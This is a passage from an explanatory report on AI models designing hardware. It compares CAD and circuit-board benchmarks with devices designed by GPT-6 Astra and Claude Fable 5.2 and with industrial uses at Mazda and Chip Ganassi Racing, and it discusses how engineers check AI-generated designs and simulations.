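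The same effect may partly explain OpenAI's 0.875. The company is teaching its models to do engineering work, and BenchCAD's original parts are public. Training of this kind is a legitimate way to improve a model, and simple parts such as brackets don't vary much. But a customer's enclosure may resemble the training material less than the test does, and the model would then do worse on it. The BenchCAD project plans a harder version, BenchCAD-Pro, with private tasks that models could not have seen in training.

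### How much of OpenAI's project do the tests cover?

The table matches each part of the work on OpenAI's device with the closest test. Terminal-Bench, in the row on firmware, is a general test of agents that work through a computer's command line. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

| Work on the device | Closest test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what it does and how it looks | None of those described here | These choices have no single correct answer |
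| Designing the enclosure | BenchCAD 2.0 and Parametric CAD Bench v3 | The tests specify the part in advance |
| Making the parts fit together | The assemblies in BenchCAD 2.0, and CADEngBench | Digital parts do not vary as real ones do |
| Designing the circuit | EEBench and the 20 pcbGPT tasks | Nobody has to build the circuit |
| Routing the board | The PCBWorld boards | The components are already in place |
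| Writing the firmware | General programming tests such as Terminal-Bench | Success does not depend on a new circuit board |
| Preparing for manufacture | None of those described here | A factory's limits and methods play no part |

None of the tests with published tasks and scoring covers the case, board, firmware and manufacture together. Keil's desk-lamp test, LuxoBench, probably comes closest, since a lamp needs both mechanical and electrical parts. In October, LuxoBench found that models were not quite ready. But a lamp doesn't need much firmware, and none of the tests involves making thousands of copies.

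High scores on the separate tests would not guarantee success on the whole device. A model could design a good case and a good board, but the USB socket might not line up with its opening. An agent that works on the whole device can notice and fix such a conflict, but it can't do so when each part is tested separately.

The tests are also weakest on the problems that OpenAI admitted to. Zhang, Liu and colleagues say that their parts follow the dimensions in industrial standards, but that BenchCAD does not check all of the standards' manufacturing tolerances and material requirements. The jump from 0.594 to 0.875 is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's next model will be better at producing a specified shape, but much weaker evidence that it will leave room for a screwdriver or make walls thick enough to mould.

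## Have other AI models designed working devices?

Yes. Reports from November 2026 describe four working devices that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 designed and people built. Three came from Anthropic's own project, and the fourth was a hobbyist's synthesizer module. The reports include details that are missing for OpenAI's device, such as the original requests and the faults people found.

### Anthropic's speakerphone, hub and virtual pet

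Anthropic began testing Claude on basic circuits a little over a year earlier, with the board maker Diode Computers. The early tasks were small, such as reading a chip's datasheet and working out which other parts the chip needs to run. For the report of 9 November 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to design three complete devices: a speakerphone, a hub for a voice assistant, and a handheld virtual pet.

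The speakerphone is the closest match to OpenAI's device, since both are small gadgets for talking through a computer. According to *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 built 3 devices on Higgs Field* (Rhodes, 2026), the request was for a puck that plugs into a computer over USB-C and has microphones, a speaker, Bluetooth and a PCB antenna. The "Higgs Field" in the headline has nothing to do with the project.

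A PCB antenna is a strip of copper on the board, and it makes the board considerably harder to design. Bluetooth radio waves are about 125 millimetres long, and a simple antenna is a quarter of that length, or about 31 millimetres. It can be somewhat shorter on a board because the board's material slows the waves. Ground copper, a metal part or even the plastic case can detune the antenna if it is too close. Ordinary rule checks do not measure any of this. If the antenna came on a ready-made Bluetooth module, the module's maker had already done most of the antenna design.

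Claude wrote the specifications, drew the schematics, positioned the components and routed the tracks. It also designed a 3D-printable enclosure, wrote the firmware and prepared the parts list. Engineers then assembled the prototypes and ran the firmware under Claude's direction. EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) identifies Diode as the company that assembled the prototypes.

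"Under Claude's direction" could mean anything from a printed list of steps to a conversation at the workbench. Diode's staff build circuit boards for a living, so they could probably have followed instructions as vague as "fit the connector", which might have led a beginner to solder it on backwards.

### How Claude revised the boards

Claude revised its own layouts as it worked. On the speakerphone, for example, it moved some signals to other pins of a chip, which eased crowding in one area and freed space on the board.

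A swap like this is risky only if the firmware still uses the old pin number. The finished speakerphone works, so its board and firmware must use the same pin assignments. Claude may have updated both together or corrected the firmware after a test.

On the voice-assistant hub, Claude started with the USB and Ethernet connections, working through them one pair of tracks at a time, and later redrew the paths of connections that crossed. USB and Ethernet carry fast signals, and EconoTimes reports that Claude specified the routes and spacing of the tracks to preserve the signals' timing. A signal travels roughly 15 centimetres along a typical board in a nanosecond, so if one track of a pair is 15 millimetres longer than the other, its half of the signal arrives about a tenth of a nanosecond late. That delay can disrupt a very fast connection, though it matters little on a slow one.

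Rhodes reports that Claude Fable 5.2 also routed tracks with high-speed signals, high currents or sensitivity to noise before less critical ones. Earlier Claude models sometimes placed connectors backwards or put supporting parts too far from their chips. A backwards USB socket is an expensive mistake because the board can pass its electrical checks even if the socket faces the middle of the case.

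Anthropic attributes the improvement mainly to better handling of complex geometric problems. Fable 5 scored 25 percent on PCB Gym, the company's internal test of placement and routing, and Fable 5.2 scored 69 percent. The published accounts of OpenAI's device do not describe any revisions.

### What "no fixes to the circuitry" covers

Anthropic's central result is that the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry. Human engineers often fall short of this. A misspelt connection name or a pair of crossed wires is enough to require a fix, and both errors have reached manufactured boards.

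The result covers only the circuits. Someone could still have had to print the enclosure twice, or correct the firmware ten times before the speaker made a sound. Such problems add little to the cost of a prototype, but they would mean that Claude got less of the work right the first time.

Three successes are also a small sample. If Anthropic chose the three devices in advance and built each design once, the results are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37 percent (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). If the company picked the three from more attempts, the results are even weaker evidence of the rate. They do show that the model can design a working board with a radio and fast data connections.

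Diode's part in the project makes it harder to predict what an ordinary customer would get. The company had helped train Claude on this kind of work. According to Ur Rehman, Claude drafted about 250 reference designs, each a reusable circuit for a particular component, within two weeks. These designs later helped make Claude better at electrical engineering. Diode also keeps a private library of circuits it has used in real products, including tested pieces of board layout. If Claude drew on that library for the speakerphone, some of the hardest parts of the board may have been ready to use. The accounts of the three devices do not mention whether it did.

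The speakerphone has worked through weeks of use, but Anthropic says it has not tested how the devices will hold up over a longer period or whether they would pass commercial certification. The lack of certification testing is a serious gap for a device with Bluetooth.

### A synthesizer module built at home

Twenty days after Anthropic's report, *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2* (Svensson, 2026) described a similar project by a hobbyist working without a laboratory or specialist partner. Svensson asked Claude to design a module for playing background chords because the one that seemed most suitable was always out of stock.

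Eurorack is a format for synthesizers that musicians assemble from separate modules, mounted side by side in a frame. Svensson asked Claude for a synthesizer that could play several notes at once, receive them through a small MIDI socket (MIDI is the standard way for musical instruments to exchange notes), and display the shape of its sound wave. The prompt also included a filter, control over how each note swells and fades, and possibly an echo-like reverb. Svensson suggested a width of 12 units, or about 61 millimetres, and told Claude to use parts that were available.

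The design was complete after what Svensson calls "a bit of back and forth". Claude worked for about thirty minutes in total, which included writing the software and making pictures of the module. It also found suppliers for the components, which had to come from four vendors.

Svensson measured the parts when they arrived because some of their dimensions were not in any datasheet. The measurements led to a small revision of the board before Svensson ordered it. Better reasoning alone would not have solved this problem, because someone had to measure the physical parts.

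The factory received its files through an ordinary website and delivered the boards in about a week. The delivery included blank boards for the front panel, a common way to avoid making a separate metal part. Svensson soldered the components with a step-by-step guide that Claude had written. The only mishap was a burnt-out resistor, which Svensson blames on a multimeter set to the wrong mode. Svensson had set aside a weekend for repairs, but the module worked once the software was installed.

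The whole project cost about $200, partly because the board maker's minimum order was five boards. It took at most twenty days, if Svensson started after reading Anthropic's report, as the post implies. That is faster than OpenAI's combined "under a week" and "under a month", but the comparison is not very fair, because Svensson needed only one hand-soldered module with no enclosure, while a factory had to assemble OpenAI's batch.

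The thirty-minute figure excludes the time Svensson spent measuring, ordering and soldering. Svensson's earlier boards were simpler and took several evenings each, but Svensson spent part of that time learning the design software. An engineer who already knew the software would save less time.

Svensson doesn't consider the project particularly advanced. It is built around the Daisy Seed3, a ready-made board with a microcontroller that does most of the sound processing. Claude's circuit mainly connects the board to power, controls and sockets. Using a ready-made board was sensible, and a human hobbyist would likely have done the same, but it removed much of the difficult electronics work.

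Svensson also calls the module's ergonomics "terrible" because the knobs are so crowded. They are adequate for this module, which Svensson intends to set once and leave alone, but musicians adjust most modules constantly while playing. A design-rule check can confirm that the copper tracks are 0.2 millimetres apart, but it doesn't test whether fingers fit between the knobs. For example, knobs 12 millimetres wide on shafts 15 millimetres apart would leave a gap of 3 millimetres, which is far too narrow for a thumb even though it is ample for manufacturing.

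OpenAI's admission about assembly details suggests a similar weakness. In both cases the electronics apparently worked, but the design didn't adequately account for how a person would handle the hardware. Svensson's module is better evidence of this, because the post explains exactly what is wrong with it.

### A microphone circuit that failed in 2024

Svensson wonders how Claude would manage with a purely analogue module, which has no microcontroller or software. Language models did very badly at this kind of circuit in June 2024, when *Testing Generative AI for Circuit Board Design* (Haldane, 2024) evaluated three leading models on the work of an expert board designer: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic. Haldane's company, JITX, sells software for designing boards in code.

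The models were already good at extracting data. Gemini produced an error-free table of a small Bluetooth chip's 95 pins from its 820-page datasheet. Models could also turn a picture of a schematic into a netlist that was about 95 percent correct, though they added a few resistors that weren't in the schematic.

The three models were poor at choosing parts. Haldane asked for components to link a robot's motors in a chain with optical cable. Each motor needed a switch with three ports, so that data could enter, leave and reach the motor's own controller. All three models instead suggested a chip with a single connection. They also recommended large optical units meant for data centres. Haldane attributes this to the models answering for the typical use of optical cable, in data centres, rather than for the cramped, shaking joint of a robot.

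The hardest task was to design a microphone amplifier that made sounds between 100 and 20,000 hertz ten times stronger. Claude gave the best of the three answers, but its circuit would not have worked. The circuit fed the signal into the wrong input of the amplifier and lacked necessary connections. It also had a capacitor between the microphone's signal and ground instead of in line with the signal.

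The effect of that capacitor is easy to estimate. Together with the 2,200-ohm resistor that Claude chose, its 1 microfarad starts to drain away sounds above

1 ÷ (2π × 2,200 × 0.000001) ≈ 72 hertz,

which is below the entire range that the amplifier was supposed to strengthen. A tone of 1,000 hertz, in the middle of the range of speech, would reach the amplifier at about a fourteenth of its original strength. Haldane suspects that Claude added the capacitor out of habit, because datasheets and articles so often recommend one between a chip's power supply and ground.

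Claude's design was also three times as large and expensive as a reference circuit from the chip maker Texas Instruments. Haldane tried various prompts and reported the best answer for each task, so these results were close to the best available at the time. In September 2026, Posch summarised the 2024 conclusion as "you might as well just do it all by hand". That is fair for the circuits but too harsh on the datasheet work, which Haldane found useful.

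By 2026, Claude had designed a speakerphone with working microphones. The two projects do not show how much of this progress came from much better models and how much from better working conditions. Haldane's models mostly answered in a chat, with no feedback to show that the microphone signal was going to ground. Diode's software can automatically simulate an analogue circuit and return the results to Claude. Such a simulation would have exposed the misplaced capacitor at once.

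The speakerphone may not have needed an analogue amplifier. Many modern microphones contain their own amplifier and send out digital data, so the designer only has to connect a few pins correctly. Svensson's module also processes sound digitally. The successes of November 2026 therefore show that models have become good at choosing and connecting ready-made parts, but they are weaker evidence that models can design original analogue circuits, where the 2024 models failed most clearly.

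### A clock case and a DJ controller

Two other projects from 2026 cover only part of the work of designing a device. In July, Lee Hutchinson had language models design the case of a digital clock. Scheffers (2026) writes in *Ever Seen Claude Use Fusion 360?* that Hutchinson is not a mechanical engineer and dislikes the interface of Fusion, Autodesk's widely used CAD program. He connected the models to Fusion through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a model call another program's functions instead of clicking through its menus.

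Hutchinson first used a version of the Chinese model Qwen that ran on his own hardware. It completed most of one request and made mistakes on another. He then used the more powerful Claude models, which finished the work. Both had the same access to Fusion, so the difference in results probably came from the models, although Claude may have benefited from starting with Qwen's attempt.

The clock's case had to fit existing electronics, which is easier than designing a case and a board together. Hutchinson also set up the clock's time synchronisation himself and wrote the display program with help from Claude Code. The project is a good example of a model replacing one specialist, the mechanical engineer, but it has little bearing on whether a model can design a whole product.

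The other partial case is a mini DJ controller, a small control panel for mixing music, for which GPT-6 Astra bought the parts in September 2026. Buying parts is a useful skill, as Svensson's four vendors and the hobbyist's missing temperature sensor suggest, but a model can successfully order a socket that does not fit the board. Without evidence that anyone assembled and used the controller, it does not count as a working device.

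### How the projects compare

The table sets these cases beside OpenAI's device. "Firmware" includes any software that the device needs in order to run.

| Project | What the AI designed | What people did | Built? | Worked? | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's device for Codex (GPT-6 Astra) | Case, board and firmware | Two employees ran the project, and a contract manufacturer built the prototypes | Yes, a small batch | Presumably, but with no published test results | A summary, a drawing of the case, and an admission of manufacturing flaws |
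| Anthropic's three devices (Claude Fable 5.2) | Case, board and firmware | Anthropic made the requests, and Diode's engineers assembled the devices and ran the firmware | Yes | Yes, without circuit fixes, and the speakerphone for weeks | The speakerphone request, examples of revisions, and untested points |
| Svensson's synthesizer (Claude Fable 5.2) | Front panel, board and firmware | Svensson wrote the prompt, measured the parts and soldered the module | Yes, one module | Yes, but it is awkward to play | The prompt, time, cost, code and design files |
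| Hutchinson's clock (Qwen and Claude) | Case and part of the firmware | Hutchinson set up the time synchronisation and handled the assembly | Yes | Yes, after Claude finished the case | An article and a project page with code |
| Mini DJ controller (GPT-6 Astra) | Unclear, though Astra bought the parts | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | The purchase of the parts |

OpenAI's project has two things the others lacked. The first is assembly by a contract manufacturer. Diode had worked with Claude for a year, and Svensson knew every part of the module before soldering it. A contract manufacturer normally has only the files and whatever answers the customer sends, so gaps in the design cause trouble sooner. However, OpenAI's hardware team may have known its manufacturer well.

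OpenAI also set a condition about human edits, though the condition still allows detailed instructions. The accounts of Anthropic's devices do not mention such a condition, so Diode's engineers might have edited a few files without contradicting those accounts. Svensson's post does not make clear who changed the board after the measurements.

On most other points, OpenAI's project is the least well documented of those that produced a complete device. Anthropic describes specific decisions on individual boards and says how long one of the devices has been in use. Svensson goes further by publishing the design files, so any engineer can run the rule checks and see how much of the circuit simply follows the instructions for the Daisy Seed3. They could also order the same boards and build a second module. Svensson had no product to promote and lists the module's faults.

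### Why failures are harder to find

People are more likely to write about a device that works than one that does not. Suppose 100 hobbyists ask a model to design a circuit board, and 30 end up with a working device. If half of those 30 write about it, but only one in twenty of the other 70 do, there will be 15 reports of success and three or four of failure. About four in five reports would describe a success, although seven in ten projects had failed.

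These numbers are invented, and the true success rate could be much higher. But companies have an even stronger reason than hobbyists to be selective about which results they publish. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models, and Diode sells circuit boards that it designs with AI. A lab that tried to make six devices and failed with three would have little incentive to mention the failures.

One genuine example is enough to show that a model can design a working device, even if the published cases were selected in this way. But this selection makes those cases a poor guide to whether the next attempt will succeed. A better estimate would come from choosing a list of devices in advance and publishing every result, including the failures.

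## Who uses such models for engineering work, and what checks do they keep?

OpenAI's engineers use its models for routine work as well as side projects. 凤凰网 reports that the company's hardware and infrastructure teams use Codex and ChatGPT to create and edit CAD models, prepare manufacturing drawings, set up simulations and review designs. Their work includes robotics and computing infrastructure. The carmaker Mazda and the American racing team Chip Ganassi Racing are trying the models on vehicle design.

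### Routine work at OpenAI

These jobs are smaller than designing a whole device, and an engineer can inspect each result before anyone relies on it, though some results are harder to check than others. A manufacturing drawing gives a part's dimensions, tolerances, material and surface finish, and the factory normally works to it. If the AI model gives the hole for a bearing a tolerance of ±0.2 millimetres when the bearing needs ±0.01, the factory can deliver a useless part that matches the drawing. The mistake can be hard to spot because it is a single number on a crowded sheet, and the CAD model may be correct.

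In a design review, the model checks someone else's work for faults. This seems the safest use, since a false alarm wastes only a few minutes, but it can make people less careful. If an engineer finds 80 percent of the faults in a design and the model independently finds 70 percent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent. If the engineer skims because the model has already checked the design, and so finds only 40 percent, together they miss 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 percent, which is hardly better than the 20 percent the engineer would have missed alone.

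OpenAI is still looking for human specialists. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略* (2026) reported 27 openings on the company's website under the keyword "robotics" on 19 September, up from 11 in May. They included jobs in gear design, motors, circuit boards and manufacturing, as well as one for a lawyer. The openings suggest that OpenAI does not expect its models to replace this kind of expertise soon, although they don't show whether it has hired anyone.

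The company's chip designers use the models too. In a post on chip design dated 18 November 2026, OpenAI reports that its models improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models, and that the company is applying the same approach to hardware from the chip maker AMD.

Digital circuits are unusually easy to check. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a computer can try them all on the old and new versions. For larger circuits, engineers have software that can often prove that two versions always give the same output, which no software can do for a plastic case. Engineers still need other tests to find out whether the new version is faster or runs cooler.

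### What the growth in tokens measures

The hardware team's use of the models has grown 23-fold since February 2026, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI measures this use in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. Steady growth over about nine months would mean that use doubled every two months. This growth is good evidence that the models have become part of the team's work, although OpenAI's staff have more reason than most engineers to try the company's products.

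The figure is much weaker evidence that the team designs more or better hardware. Failed attempts use tokens too, and an agent uses more each time it reads an error report or looks at a new screenshot. For example, if twice as many engineers used the models, each gave them twice as many tasks, and each task took 5.75 times as many tokens, total use would grow 23-fold (2 × 2 × 5.75) but the number of tasks only fourfold. Total use may also still be modest after a 23-fold increase if it started very low.

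Use and output can move in opposite directions. In the routing study with Claude Haiku 5.5, the model passed far more boards with less than a hundredth of the calls, so a team that measured its progress by tokens would have recorded a steep drop.

More useful figures would be the time from a request to an approved drawing, the number of corrections reviewers made, and the number of errors that reached the factory. 凤凰网's account includes none of these. OpenAI writes that the models help its teams test ideas and iterate faster, but trying more versions does not necessarily lead to a better part.

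### Mazda's simulations

OpenAI's research collaboration with Mazda involves the carmaker's aerodynamics and crash-safety engineers. IT之家 reports that the engineers use simulations of airflow and structures to look for new vehicle designs that better balance styling, performance and cost. These aims often conflict. For instance, a lower, shorter nose might reduce drag, but it leaves less metal to crumple in a collision.

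An agent could be valuable here even if it contributes no original design ideas. Each new car shape needs a fresh simulation set-up, and if the agent can prepare one in minutes, the engineers can compare many more shapes. IT之家 reports no drag figures, crash results or time savings from the project, so the benefits to Mazda are still unclear.

When engineers compare many simulated designs, the best result may be due to an error in the simulation. Suppose 1,000 shapes actually have the same drag, and the simulation's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 1 percent. The best-looking shape will typically appear about 3 percent better than the average. A faster agent makes this problem worse by adding candidates. Engineers can guard against it by retesting the few best shapes with another method, such as a wind tunnel.

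BMW has chosen a different approach with the French AI company Mistral. Just Auto's *BMW joins forces with Mistral AI on crash simulation* describes "Large Industry Models", which the companies train on engineering and simulation data from vehicle development and safety testing. BMW argues that this builds specialist knowledge into the model itself. A general model such as Astra has to get that knowledge from the documents, software and people around it. Specialised training may well help with crashes, because they are hard to simulate and a carmaker has a great deal of private data on them. But the models still need checks, since a new car may differ from the old ones in the data.

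### Chip Ganassi Racing's missing drawings

IT之家 reports that Chip Ganassi Racing, a team in the American IndyCar series, is testing whether OpenAI's models can turn 3D scans of parts into editable CAD models and manufacturing drawings, which would help when the original design files are missing.

A scan records the surface of one particular part as a cloud of points or a mesh of triangles. An editable model needs flat faces, cylinders and dimensions, so the AI has to work out what the designer intended. If a hole in the scan measures 8.06 millimetres, the designer may have specified 8.00, and the extra 0.06 may be wear, a manufacturing deviation or an error in the scan. Copying 8.06 into the model would then repeat that discrepancy in every replacement part.

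To check the result, an engineer can lay the CAD model over the scan and look for differences. This reveals a missing hole or a misplaced edge, but if a hole in the scanned part is worn, a model that copies the wear will match the scan better than a correct one. A scan also contains no information about tolerances, and little or none about the alloy or how the maker hardened it. Somebody has to get that information from a person who knows the part, from old purchase records or from tests on the metal.

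The team's collaboration with OpenAI predates this project and covers more than parts. Chip Ganassi Racing (2025) announced it in February 2025 as a way to improve track performance and automate office work. OpenAI's page about the collaboration describes tools that connect car set-up records, sensor readings, driver feedback and simulator runs, and help engineers narrow down what is worth testing before a race. Engineers, strategists and drivers then interpret the results and decide what to do.

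That arrangement protects the team from bad suggestions, since someone has to agree to them first. It offers less protection against missing a good option, because the engineers don't see what the tool left off the list. They could get an idea of how often this happens by occasionally testing something the tool had rejected.

Neither partner's descriptions of the work include a measured gain, such as a lap time or hours saved. Race results would be weak evidence of a gain, because the team had already won two championships in a row when the collaboration began. OpenAI also sponsors the team and will be the main partner of its number 10 car for the full 2027 season, so the team's praise is less independent than a paying customer's would be.

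In an August article published by Chip Ganassi Racing (2026), the team's owner, Chip Ganassi, said that the team often has no time during the season for some of the tools available to it, and that it planned to get better at using them in the off-season. The partnership was then in its second season, and OpenAI's own researchers were on hand. An ordinary engineering company would probably need longer to get much out of the same models.

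### OpenAI's statements on safe deployment

OpenAI's November post has a section headed "Safely deploying with industry collaborators". Summaries of the post by 凤凰网 and IT之家 mention no specific risks to customers or the public, no limits on what the models may design, and no rule about who must approve a design. The closest they come is reporting OpenAI's admission that its own device had manufacturing flaws.

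"Safely" could refer to several problems that call for different measures. A part that breaks can injure someone, so parts need testing and a person responsible for approving them. Mazda's unreleased designs and the racing team's set-up data are valuable to competitors, so it matters who can read them and whether OpenAI may train on them. A model that can reconstruct a racing part from a scan could also reconstruct a weapon part. Review by the customer would not reduce that risk, because the customer would be the one misusing the model.

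Public attention has mostly gone to the first of these problems. IBTimes UK's *GPT-6 Astra's 'Vibecoded' Machine Parts Thrill the Internet* (2026), published five days after Astra's release, reports engineers' warnings that none of the machine parts in popular online videos were safe to build. The engineers point out that a part can match the intended shape on screen and still be the wrong part in the factory. It is sensible to assume that a load-bearing part designed by such a model is unsafe until someone has checked it. That assumption would be too strong for everything such a model designs, because a badly designed case for a desk gadget is mostly a nuisance.

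According to the article, Astra scored 95.9 percent on the original BenchCAD only when it could test its designs and try again. Such automatic checks are useful, but they compare a shape with a target that doesn't specify how much force the part must withstand.

### A stress result that looks right

An engineer's check of a simulation has to cover the inputs as well as the result. Take a small aluminium arm that holds a 10-kilogram motor on a robot. It is 100 millimetres long, 20 wide and 5 thick, and one end is fixed. The AI sets up the simulation and enters the motor's weight, 98 newtons, at the free end. For a simple arm like this, the highest bending stress is

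6 × force × length ÷ (width × thickness²) = 6 × 98 × 100 ÷ (20 × 5²) ≈ 118 megapascals.

The AI has chosen a common heat-treated aluminium alloy, 6061-T6, which starts to bend permanently at about 275 megapascals. The arm therefore seems to have a safety factor of 275 ÷ 118, or about 2.3. The software's coloured plot shows the highest stress at the fixed end, where engineers would expect it.

The first calculation was correct for a robot that stands still, but this robot also moves. If it lowers the motor and stops it by decelerating it at twice the acceleration of gravity, the arm has to carry three times the motor's weight. The stress then rises to about 353 megapascals, and the arm bends permanently.

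The wrong material is even harder to notice. The same alloy is available in a soft, untreated form that bends permanently at about 55 megapascals. Both forms are almost equally stiff, so the simulation gives the same stress, the same small deflection and the same picture for either one. An arm made from the soft metal will fail under the motor's weight alone.

Engineers have several ways to check such a result, and most of them would miss at least one of these errors.

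| Check | What it can find | What it would miss here |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the forces at the fixed end with the intended load | A load in the wrong units or direction | The missing effect of movement |
| Calculating the stress by hand | Mistakes in the shape or the set-up | The missing effect of movement, if the engineer uses the same 98 newtons |
| Dividing the part into smaller pieces and repeating the simulation | A result that depends on how finely the software divided the part | Both errors |
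| Comparing the chosen material with the purchase order | The soft alloy, if the order specifies it | The missing effect of movement |
| Hanging the motor from a real arm | The soft alloy | The missing effect of movement, unless the test includes a sudden stop |

The hand calculation checks only the arithmetic if the engineer copies the load from the AI's report. Both answers will then be 118 megapascals, even if the load is wrong. The engineer has to get the load from another source, such as the robot's specified speed and stopping distance, and confirm the material with whoever will buy the metal. A second AI model can help with this, but it is likely to repeat any mistake in the first one's set-up if it starts from there.

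This check is best done before the simulation runs, when the inputs fit on one page and nobody has yet seen output that looks reassuring. For the robot's arm, it takes an engineer perhaps fifteen minutes. For a crash simulation with thousands of parts, checking every input by hand is impractical, so engineers also compare the simulation with physical tests of earlier cars and look most closely at whatever has changed since.
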